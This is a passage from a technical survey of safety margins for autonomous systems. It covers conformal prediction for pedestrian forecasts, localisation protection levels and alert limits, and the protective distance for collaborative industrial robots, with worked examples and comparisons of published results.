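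Each sample is a whole scene, and the scenes must be independent, so overlapping clips of the same crowd do not count separately. At 2.5 seconds each, 200 million scenes amount to about 139,000 hours of recordings. That is enough for a limit of one failure in 10 million scenes rather than one in 10 million hours. For the hourly limit, a car that encounters 20 pedestrians an hour, as in the earlier example, would need a failure probability of 1 in 200 million per encounter if nothing else prevented the harm. Splitting that probability over 20 steps raises the minimum to about 4 billion scenes.

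Collecting the data would not solve over-caution. With the minimum number of samples, the radius is the largest recorded error, so one person who turned round and ran, or one annotation mistake, would set the margin around every pedestrian.

### Several steps with one score

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) covers a whole run without splitting the budget by giving each calibration scene a single score for all its steps. The method divides each forecast error by the largest error that the predictor made in the training data for the same pair of times, which puts errors for the near and distant future on a common scale. The score is the largest of these ratios in the scene.

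Suppose the largest training errors were 0.2 metres for one step ahead and 2 metres for ten steps ahead, and calibration gives a score of 0.8. The radii are then 0.16 and 1.6 metres. The chosen probability applies to all the circles at once, because in a scene whose score is below 0.8, every error falls within its circle. A failure probability of 1 in 10 million then requires 10 million samples instead of 200 million.

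Stamouli and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated scenes with three pedestrians, 20 steps and an allowed failure rate of 10%. Of 1,000 test scenes, 973 stayed inside the new regions and 984 inside those of the 2023 method. They conclude that their regions are tighter, but both counts are far above the required 900. This is surprising for the new method, because regions calibrated with a single score on 610 scenes should contain close to 900 of the 1,000, give or take about 30. The researchers do not explain the excess, but they may have checked only some of the 210 pairs of times that the score covers.

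Their other improvement is to the optimiser. The 2023 planner uses only the latest circles, so a new forecast can block a path that was open before. In one simulated run, it rated its destination safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, and could not find a solution. Stamouli and colleagues keep the earlier circles as well. If all the circles are correct, the pedestrian must be in the area where those for a given moment overlap, so the robot only has to avoid that area. Each new circle can shrink the area but cannot enlarge it, so a plan that exists at the start remains available until the end.

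In return, the planner has to find a plan for the entire run at the first step, when the distant circles are largest. In the test, the plan covered 2.5 seconds. For a 30-second run like the one in CARLA, such a plan may not exist.

### Margins that depend on the situation

A fixed radius is too large in easy situations and too small in hard ones. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to choose the margin at each point of a path. The network's inputs are 20 measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the width of the passage and the curvature of the path. Calibration then adds the same constant to every margin to reach the chosen coverage.

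They tested it in five simulated environments, including offices and a shopping mall, with obstacles instead of pedestrians. The simulated lidar missed some glass, many obstacles were hidden, and the robot's estimate of its position drifted. The robot reached its goal safely in 91.5% of trials with learned margins and 87.8% with a fixed conformal margin. Compared with planning without a margin, learned margins lengthened the path by 4.5% and the fixed margin by 12.2% or 15.3% (the paper gives both figures).

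The robot with learned margins spent more of its path within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, 2.9% compared with 1.8%, yet it failed less often. It passed close to obstacles in wide passages and kept its distance at doorways and corners. However, the guarantee holds only on average. The network can give a difficult situation a larger margin, but the proof does not ensure that this margin is large enough.

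### Adjusting the radius during use

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the requirement that calibration and use must match. As the robot moves, it compares its earlier forecasts with where the pedestrians actually went and takes the radius from a window of recent errors. It also adjusts the failure probability λ that determines the rank:

new λ = λ + α(d − m)

Here d is the target failure rate, α is a small learning rate, and m is 1 if the latest circle missed and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ, which makes later circles larger or leaves them unchanged. A hit raises λ slightly.

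*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a target of 5%, a learning rate of 0.0008 and a window of 30 errors. Before the update, λ is 0.0495. A hit raises it to 0.04954, while a miss would have lowered it to 0.04874. Either way, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors. The robot would need about 375 hits in a row before the rule switched to the second-largest error. With these settings, the radius changes mostly because old errors drop out of the window.

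Sheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot moving across a grid among recorded pedestrians from three public datasets. A safety shield blocked any action that could lead the robot into a circle within the next three steps. The table shows the share of time the robot kept the required distance of half a grid cell in the most crowded version of each scene, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without error circles | Shield with adaptive circles |
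|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Most of the improvement came from simply avoiding the pedestrians' predicted positions. The adaptive circles added another 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which was enough to reach the 95% target in every scene. But in the GC scene, the robot's average time to reach its destination rose from 40 seconds without a shield to 74 seconds with one.

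The share of time that the robot keeps the required distance is a lenient measure of safety. In the GC scene with 200 pedestrians, the robot's minimum distance from any pedestrian averaged a quarter of a grid cell, half the required distance. A typical run must therefore have broken the safety constraint at least once, even though the robot met its target for the share of time overall.

The theory has the same weakness, because adaptive conformal prediction controls the miss rate only on average over a long period, and the misses may all come in a row. The method also reacts only after a miss. If the robot turns a corner and meets a group of running children, its first circles will be based on the people it met before.

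*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed radii until the distribution of recent errors differs too much from that of the calibration errors to be due to chance, then switches to adaptive radii. The method needs a batch of new errors to detect a change, so the robot may rely on outdated radii in the meantime.

The adaptive planner by Liang and colleagues also requires less confidence for later moments than for near ones, so that the large circles at later moments do not block every path. They show example runs, including one in which a planner without adaptive circles collided, but report no success rates.

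### Bounded shifts and pedestrians who react

Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited difference between the conditions during calibration and those during use. Lindemann and colleagues suggested it as an extension of their planner but did not test it. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two sets of conditions. If this distance is at most 1 percentage point, circles with 96% coverage in the calibration conditions have at least 95% coverage in the new ones.

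The engineers must choose the limit on the shift in advance, and they can't measure how much a street they have never visited will differ. The method also works poorly for very small failure probabilities. If the allowed failure probability is 0.25% per step, a shift of 1 percentage point could add four times that amount, so no finite radius would be large enough. For a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, the shift would have to be smaller than 1 in 10 million.

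Pedestrians who react to the robot cause a more difficult shift, because it depends on the robot's plan. Smaller circles let a car drive closer to people, who then behave differently, so the circles may be too small. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) address this by updating the plan in rounds. The first round uses a radius large enough to be safe however pedestrians react. The car carries out that plan many times, and the recorded errors give a conformal radius q for it. The next radius is q plus an allowance for how much the new plan might change the pedestrians' paths.

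The allowance depends on the new plan, and the new plan depends on the radius. The researchers resolve this with a number κ, an upper limit on how far people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with six small drones, one of which used this method, the first radius was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and q was about 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it had fallen to 1.02 metres. The radius settled in this test, but the proof that it settles near its final value does not cover the test because it requires κ to be below one third.

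The clearest results come from a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the predictor ignored. The target was 90% coverage, with 1,000 runs per round. The new method kept coverage at the target and ended with a radius of about 0.78. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on a pedestrian who did not react, had a radius of about 0.54 and coverage close to zero. Recalibrating after each round without the allowance also gave coverage close to zero at first, but coverage recovered once the radius settled.

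A pedestrian outside the circle is not necessarily in danger, and this one left it by moving away from the car. In the drone simulation, every method, including ordinary conformal prediction, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. Their method's advantage there was that the drone using it made more progress towards its goal.

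The method requires a limit on how strongly people react to the car, which is hard to justify for real pedestrians because the same approaching car can make one person stop and another run. The car must also repeat each plan hundreds of times in the same situation, without replanning during a run. These conditions are easy to meet in a simulator but much harder to meet at a real crossing.

### Robots that do not move as planned

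In the CARLA test, the researchers added slack variables because the car did not move as the planner expected. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) apply conformal prediction to this error in the robot's motion instead of to predictions of pedestrians' motion. They generate random obstacle courses, make several plans for each with an approximate model of the robot, and execute them on the true system. The score for a course is the largest distance between the robot's planned and actual states. For a new course, the planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal area by the conformal radius.

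The tests used 100 calibration courses with ten plans each. One simulated robot was a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its motion model was a neural network, and it was also subject to random disturbances. As the target probability rose from 30% to 90%, the share of plans that reached the goal without a collision rose from about 80% to about 100%. Without the margin, the share was about 55%.

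These shares exclude courses where the planner found no plan, which were more common at stricter targets. The guarantee applies to the population of courses as a whole, so the risk on a particular course may be much higher. It also assumes that the score covers every possible plan for a course, which ten plans can only approximate. With 100 calibration courses, the highest target that gives a finite radius is about 99%.

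In *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the margin while the robot is moving. Their method learns separate upper and lower error limits that depend on the robot's state, and corrects them with adaptive conformal prediction. They simulated a wheeled robot and a quadrotor that had to pass a single obstacle despite random disturbances, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. The new method succeeded in every run, while a planner that ignored the disturbances never succeeded with the wheeled robot and succeeded in 40 to 45% of runs with the quadrotor.

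A simpler adaptive method with one symmetric margin also succeeded every time, so the benefit of the new method is that the robot passes closer to the obstacle. With one kind of noise, the wheeled robot's smallest clearance in 100 runs fell from 1.3% of the obstacle's radius with the simpler method to 0.4% with the new one. The guarantee again holds on average over time. The simulation also treated the obstacle's measured position as exact, and a clearance this small leaves almost no room for error in that measurement.

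## Error bounds for a vehicle's own position

A car that misjudges its own position can leave its lane even if it predicts every other road user correctly. Developers of road vehicles and mobile robots have borrowed a scheme that aviation uses to guard against such errors in satellite navigation. Designers first set an alert limit, the largest position error the vehicle can tolerate. As the vehicle moves, the navigation software repeatedly computes a protection level, a bound that the true error may exceed only with a specified, very small probability. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the vehicle must stop relying on the position estimate.

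Suppose the alert limit is 0.57 metres to either side and the protection level is 0.40 metres, so the car is allowed to use its position. If the true error is 0.5 metres, the bound has failed, but the position is still accurate enough to identify the lane. If the true error is 0.7 metres, the car could drift out of its lane while the software rates the position as safe. Engineers call this hazardously misleading information, and the stated probability limits how often it may happen. If the protection level rises to 0.8 metres, the car must not use the position, even if the true error is only 0.1 metres. Availability is the share of time in which the position is usable.

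### From a crash rate to a failure probability

In *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Reid, Houts and colleagues, then at Ford, derived limits of this kind for American roads. They started from the safety of commercial aviation, which had 2.5 deaths per ten billion vehicle miles between 2010 and 2015, compared with 118 on roads in 2016. They describe their goal as a hundredfold improvement, but these figures give a factor of 47.

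After converting deaths to fatal crashes and rounding down, they set a target of 2 fatal crashes per ten billion miles. They assumed that one failure in 100 ends in a fatal crash, since about one in 172 police-reported crashes is fatal. They then divided the permitted failures equally between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle:

2 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.01 × (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸)

In Reid and colleagues' data, vehicle faults cause about 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile. That is almost four times the vehicle's share, though they consider that share nearly achieved.

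Localisation, which estimates the vehicle's own position, is allowed a tenth of the driving system's share of failures, or 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors pass on to planning and control. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles an hour, that is 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The researchers chose the strictest value, 10⁻⁸, which matches the figure they cite for the highest level in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars.

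### From lane width to alert limits

On a straight road, the sideways limit is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's. A freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide and the largest passenger vehicle in the study is 2.1 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. In a bend, a long vehicle needs more width. For a lane of width w whose centre line has radius r, a box of length y fits if its width is at most

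x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

Reid and colleagues allowed an error of 1.5 metres forwards or backwards on freeways, so that the car can still find its exit. For a vehicle 5.8 metres long, this makes the box 8.8 metres long. On a curve with a radius of 150 metres, the box's width, x, is 3.54 metres, so the sideways limit is (3.54 − 2.1)/2, or 0.72 metres.

An error in heading swings the ends of the car sideways, which uses up part of this limit. The researchers approximated this movement as the car's length times the angle in radians. For a 5.8-metre car, an error of 1.5 degrees uses 0.15 metres, leaving 0.57 metres for error in position. The vertical limit starts from a third of the minimum clearance under a bridge, so that the car can determine which level of an interchange it is on.

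| Road | Sideways limit | Lengthways limit | Vertical limit | Orientation limit | Sideways accuracy, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.57 m | 1.40 m | 1.30 m | 1.5° | 0.20 m |
| Local street | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 1.40 m | 0.5° | 0.10 m |

The formulas reproduce these limits. For comparison, the alert limit for the strictest type of aircraft landing in the study is 5 metres. The abstract gives the 95% vertical accuracy on freeways as 0.43 metres, but the paper's table gives the correct figure, 0.44 metres.

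The 95% figures assume Gaussian errors. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.73 standard deviations with a probability of 10⁻⁸. A limit of 0.57 metres therefore requires a standard deviation of about 0.10 metres, which puts 95% of errors below 0.20 metres. Under this assumption, the crash statistics have little effect on the 95% figures, because allowing ten times as many failures would raise the 0.20 metres only to 0.21 metres.

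The calculation also treats an hour of driving as a single draw from the distribution. If the error changes enough each minute to count as a new draw, it has 60 chances an hour to exceed the limit, which must then be about 6.4 standard deviations.

### Noise and undetected faults

A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite and computes the position that best fits those distances. Extra satellites let it check for faults, such as a satellite clock that jumps. In one common method, the software recomputes the position leaving out one satellite at a time and raises an alarm if the result moves by more than a threshold.

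A fault too small to trigger the alarm can still shift the position, so the protection level has to cover it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, limit the risk at a candidate level L, along one axis, to

2Q((L − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((L − Tₘ − bₘ)/σₘ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The part before the sum covers fault-free operation, with standard deviation σ₀ and an allowance b₀ for small constant biases. Each term in the sum covers one possible fault, m, with probability pₘ. The position computed without the faulty satellite is sound, apart from its own noise σₘ and bias bₘ, and an undetected fault can separate the two positions by at most Tₘ. The software searches for the smallest L that keeps the total within the permitted risk.

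A hypothetical receiver uses ten satellites, each faulty with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and has a permitted risk of 5 in 100 million. With all ten satellites, its position error has a standard deviation σ₀ of 0.5 metres and a bias b₀ of 0.3 metres. Noise and bias alone would require a protection level of 3.0 metres. With any one satellite excluded, the standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the bias is 0.35 metres and the detection threshold is 1.7 metres. Accounting for possible faults raises the protection level to 4.0 metres, and undetected faults make up nearly all the remaining risk.

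### Bounding the tail from above

This calculation is only as accurate as its values of σ. Suppose 99.9% of a car's sideways errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the other 0.1%, perhaps from reflected signals, have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The overall standard deviation is still 0.10 metres, and a Gaussian fitted to the data would imply that about 1 error in 70 million exceeds 0.57 metres, when about 1 in 17,000 actually does.

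A distribution fitted to the data mostly reflects the common errors, but the protection level depends on the rare ones. Engineers therefore use an overbound, a simpler distribution that gives large errors at least as much probability as they have in reality. In the example, a Gaussian that bounds the errors down to a probability of 10⁻⁸ needs a standard deviation of about 0.23 metres. This raises the protection level to 1.3 metres, more than twice the freeway limit, although the typical error has not changed.

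An overbound must also hold when errors are added together, since a position error combines errors from several satellites. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic result that if the errors and their bounds are symmetric with a single peak, the combined bounds also cover the combined error. A distribution that only fits the errors closely doesn't guarantee this, because small understatements of the error can add up.

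Gaussian overbounds are too conservative when the tails are heavy, because the σ needed to cover the tails is far too large for ordinary errors. Li and colleagues used a different curve for the middle of the distribution and kept a Gaussian for the tails. This reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% for symmetric errors and, compared with two earlier methods, by 21 to 47% for asymmetric errors. These reductions are useful but too small to bring a bound of several metres down to half a metre.

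### Satellite and inertial positioning in Hong Kong

Hu and colleagues tested their bounds on two drives in Hong Kong, combining measured distances to satellites with readings from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. They set the horizontal alert limit at 15 metres, 26 times Reid and colleagues' limit for sideways error on freeways.

| | Main drive, 21.8 km | Dense city streets, 4.5 km |
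|---|---|---|
| Largest horizontal error with a valid bound | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Average horizontal protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| Errors within a valid bound | 100% | 100% |
| Horizontal availability | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Effectively independent horizontal samples | 24 | 44 |

The position error stayed within its bounds throughout, but in the dense streets the car could use its position only a fifth of the time. Reid and colleagues require localisation to be available whenever the car drives itself. A simpler method that used only satellites had an average protection level of 193 metres in those streets and was never available on either drive.

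The perfect score is weak evidence that the risk is within the permitted 1 in 10 million per calculation. Position errors change slowly, so the more than 1,200 measurements on each drive amount to a few dozen independent ones at most. With no failures in 44 samples, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million independent samples, or 57 years of continuous driving at one sample a minute. Hu and colleagues describe the results as consistency checks.

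The main drive also shows why a stated standard deviation is not enough to bound the error. Under the Gaussian model, at most 0.27% of horizontal errors should exceed three standard deviations, but 79% did. The estimated position was on average 7.2 metres too far north, probably because of signal delays in the upper atmosphere. The model treated such errors as random noise, but the bound remained valid because it included the bias allowance.

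In another test, the researchers added 30 metres to one satellite's distance and subtracted 30 metres from another's for one second. The resulting shift reached 97% of the alarm threshold, so no alarm sounded. The horizontal error was 9.6 metres, within the protection level of 14.1 metres. A longer fault is harder to cover because the software also uses measurements from the previous 15 seconds. Removing only the latest distance leaves the earlier faulty ones in the calculation.

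### LiDAR positioning on mobile robots

Indoors and underground, robots often track their position by matching each lidar scan to a map they build as they go. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, bounded the error of this method without using probabilities. They assumed that every sensor error stays within a fixed limit and tracked all the positions consistent with those limits. If the robot's motion places it between 10.0 and 10.6 metres along a corridor and the lidar places it between 10.4 and 11.0, it must be between 10.4 and 10.6.

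Zhu and colleagues compared their regions with 99.73% regions from methods that assume Gaussian noise. On public recordings from a wheeled robot, a drone and robots in difficult places such as caves, the new regions contained the true position 100% of the time. For PALoc, one of the Gaussian methods, the best average coverage was 74% on the wheeled robot and 47% on the drone. PALoc's coverage on the wheeled robot rose from 13% to 74% when they increased the assumed noise, so poor noise settings explain part of the gap, although Zhu and colleagues rule them out and blame the Gaussian distribution.

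The new method also depends on detecting when the lidar is uninformative. In a long corridor, scans look much the same from one metre to the next, so they cannot fix the robot's position along the corridor. The method ignores the lidar in any direction where it is uninformative and keeps the wider interval from the motion sensors. Without this step, coverage in a long-corridor recording fell from 100% to zero.

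The guarantee holds only while sensor errors stay within the assumed limits. These limits come from manufacturers' specifications and separate calibration data, enlarged by a fixed factor. Some approximation errors were estimated by random sampling, which is weaker than a proof. In three indoor tests, the intervals averaged 1.8 metres, about half the length of PALoc's when both covered every error. The maximum interval length allowed for local streets is 0.58 metres.

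### Learned components and maps

Every receiver in range uses the same satellites, so years of monitoring provide estimates of how often a satellite fails. A neural network's mistakes depend on the scene in front of it, and no comparable record exists. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) studied a camera system that helps an aircraft land. A network locates the corners of the runway, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position and orientation. They had no measured fault rates, so they assumed that each corner estimate fails independently with the same probability.

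Suppose the permitted risk from faults is 5 in 100 million and each of four corners fails in 1 image out of 100,000. The fault test can then miss at most 1 fault in 800. If each corner really fails in 1 image out of 1,000, the risk with the same test could be up to 100 times the permitted level.

The assumption that errors are independent is just as important. Four corners provide eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, so the software can compute a position without one corner, but not without two. If the network mistakes another line for the runway's edge, it may misplace two corners at once. Sensor misalignment affects every landmark, so leaving out one at a time would not remove the error. A one-degree shift between a camera and a lidar displaces objects 100 metres away by 1.75 metres, according to a calculation in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

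Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization*, trained a neural network to estimate the uncertainty of matching lidar scans to a map, which improved the accuracy of the combined position estimate by 2 centimetres. This gain in average accuracy does not show that the predicted uncertainty bounds rare errors. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound errors in robot mapping and localisation. By the formula given earlier, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ for these bounds would require about 100 million calibration samples.

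Map errors add to the error in the vehicle's estimate of its position. Reid and colleagues state their limits relative to the map and combine the two errors by adding their variances. If a car finds its lane by comparing a satellite position with a map, and the total standard deviation must stay within 0.10 metres, a map with a standard deviation of 0.06 metres limits the receiver's to 0.08 metres.

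Map error at a given place is the same on every trip, whereas adding variances treats it as random noise. If a map shows a lane line 0.4 metres from its real position, every car that relies on the map misjudges its position relative to that line by 0.4 metres, and taking more measurements of the car's position does not average the error out. After roadworks, the map may be wrong by a whole lane.

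Ordinary cars could supply data for more frequent map updates, but they measure their positions less accurately than survey vehicles do. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) examines the effect of using such data to train networks that draw maps as a car drives. Errors in the recorded positions distort the map labels used for training. If a network learns these distortions, its maps can contain the same kind of error as the position estimates a car would check against them.

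## Keeping an industrial robot at a safe distance from people

An industrial robot arm usually stands on a fixed base and has a sensor in every joint, so its controller can compute the arm's position far more precisely than a car can compute its own position on a road. Locating the people around the arm is harder. Factories traditionally avoided this problem by putting a fence around the robot. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with sensors that measure the distance to the nearest person. The robot slows down as that person approaches and stops before they can reach it.

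*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in two working factory cells. A laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both are empty. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed rises in proportion to the person's distance. The inner field therefore has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time.

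### The protective distance, term by term

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots published in 2016, gives a formula for the smallest safe distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, write it as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it stops in 0.4 seconds. The sensor takes 0.1 seconds to report the person, and the robot's controller takes another 0.1 seconds to start braking. The sensor can detect objects 40 millimetres across, and its measurement of the person's position may be off by 0.10 metres. The last column shows the result if the sensor's delay and position uncertainty both double.

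| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance | Doubled delay and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.96 m | 1.12 m |
| S_r | the robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
| S_s | the robot's movement while it brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| C | how far a hand can reach into the field before the sensor detects it | 8 × (40 − 14) mm | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
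| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | from the sensor | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | from the robot | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| S_p | total | | 1.68 m | 2.04 m |

Engineers must assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second unless they measure the person's actual speed. Doubling the position uncertainty adds 0.10 metres to the safe distance, while doubling the delay adds 0.26 metres because the person and the robot both keep moving for another tenth of a second.

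If the arm can reach 0.8 metres from its base in every direction, a fixed field around it grows from 19.3 to 25.3 square metres. A factory without room for the extra 6 square metres could keep the old field and slow the robot instead. By the same formula, the robot's top speed would fall from 1 to 0.72 metres per second, and a movement at constant speed would take 39% longer.

The uncertainty in the robot's own position, Z_r, is small but not always negligible. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts it at about 0.1 millimetres. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, found differences of 7 to 11 millimetres between the position they computed for an arm's tool and the position in the manufacturer's model. The arm's repeatability, meaning how closely it returns to the same point, was 0.1 millimetres, but repeatability does not measure how far that point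 is from the intended one.

Assumptions about the person often matter more than either uncertainty term. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace (2026)* applies the formula to a small arm with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. It assumes people approach at 0.8 metres per second, half the usual value, which reduces S_h from 0.37 to 0.18 metres. The two uncertainty terms total only 0.04 metres.

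Other researchers try to predict the person's movement. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that standard monitoring causes needless stops because it assumes people move at a constant velocity. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to compute how close the person and robot would come while the robot stops. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a robot handing over an object adjusts its path using a forecast of the operator's hand movement and the uncertainty in that forecast.

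The formula has no term for a person the sensor fails to detect. Z_d covers only the error in a position the sensor has reported.

### Performance levels and overlooked people

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, made the distance formula binding on anyone who follows the standard. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the second part of the standard, which covers complete robot cells, now incorporates ISO/TS 15066. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and the mandatory Annex L contains the formulas. Another mandatory annex sets the minimum reliability for each safety function. The 2011 edition listed speed and separation monitoring as an option but gave few details.

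That reliability is a performance level under ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems in machinery. Each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
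| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d. Engineers calculate the hourly rate of dangerous failures from the parts of the control system. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots (2026)* lists what goes into the assessment: the degree of redundancy, the average time before a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects automatically, and protection against one cause disabling several channels. For example, if a relay sticks dangerously once every 100,000 hours and a self-test catches 99% of such faults in time, about one dangerous failure remains every ten million hours.

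This calculation works for parts that wear out or break, but a neural network can overlook a person even when every part is working. Suppose a network misses a worker crouching behind a trolley. The self-tests find no fault, because the camera and the processor are working as designed. A second computer running the same network on the same image would miss her too, so duplicating the hardware does not help.

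If 20 people an hour enter the field and the network misses one in 10,000, it misses someone once every 500 hours. That is 20,000 times the rate of a processor that fails dangerously once in ten million hours. As with a car's missed pedestrians, only some of these misses would end in danger, and the processor's failure rate does not show how many. ISO 13849 treats design errors as systematic faults, which it addresses through rules on how engineers specify, build and test the system, not through the hourly hardware failure rate.

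### Measurement uncertainty in IEC TS 62998

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, covers some of what a hardware failure rate leaves out. It applies to new types of sensor and to combinations of sensors, such as a camera with a radar. Manufacturers must state a measurement's uncertainty, the probability that the true value lies within that range, and the conditions, such as lighting and dust, under which these figures hold.

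A value for Z_d therefore needs to come with the probability that an error will exceed it. Suppose a camera's distance errors average 5 centimetres and have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The average plus one standard deviation is 8 centimetres, but if the errors are Gaussian, 16% of them are larger than that. Only one error in a million would exceed a margin of 19 centimetres. If the errors had heavier tails, as in the satellite positioning example, the margin would have to be larger to give the same probability.

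Bricher and Müller calculated their error bounds by adding one standard deviation to the average error. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the bound is too weak for a protective distance.

The specification also requires evidence that a sensor detects people. It sets no specific test for neural networks, whose misses may depend on clothing, posture and background.

### Four learned detectors beside a robot arm

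Bricher and Müller used an ordinary depth camera and four neural networks to protect a worker beside a KUKA arm. Two networks located the whole body, one by drawing a box around it and one by outlining it. The other two located body parts, one by estimating joint positions and one by outlining each part. When the worker came too close, the robot slowed to a speed at which contact should not injure them. This second form of protection is called power and force limiting.

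The researchers measured the longest delay between a signal light and the robot's slowdown. They then compared the networks' position estimates with those from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on one person's body. In the final test, the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while the worker did other tasks nearby. They ran this test ten times for each method.

| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Error in depth | Time per cycle |
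|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body box | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Body outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Joint positions | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part outlines | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Certified laser scanner | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
| No sensor, always slow | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

The most accurate network was also the slowest. Its depth error was 6 centimetres smaller than the joint-position network's, but the person could walk 81 centimetres further before the robot had slowed down. The cycle time was still the same with both networks. Bricher and Müller report that the joint-position network performed less well when objects hid part of the body, which sometimes slowed the robot unnecessarily.

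The best networks cut the cycle time by about 15% compared with the scanner, partly by allowing smaller distances and partly by letting the robot move faster near people. With the scanner, the robot slowed to 5 centimetres per second, the limit for contact with the head, whenever someone was near. The networks that recognised body parts allowed 10 centimetres per second near a hand and 20 near a thigh, and saved 4.2 seconds. The whole-body networks could not use these higher limits and saved only 1.4 to 2.1 seconds.

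The experiment does not show that the networks are as safe as the scanner. The body-box network missed the person entirely in certain poses, and reducing position errors would not fix that. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system.

### Predicting a worker's movements with conformal regions

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, estimated the number of dangerous failures per hour for a learned system. One network finds 13 body joints in images from two cameras and estimates the error in each joint's estimated position. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict the joints' positions over the next 0.4 seconds, again with error estimates.

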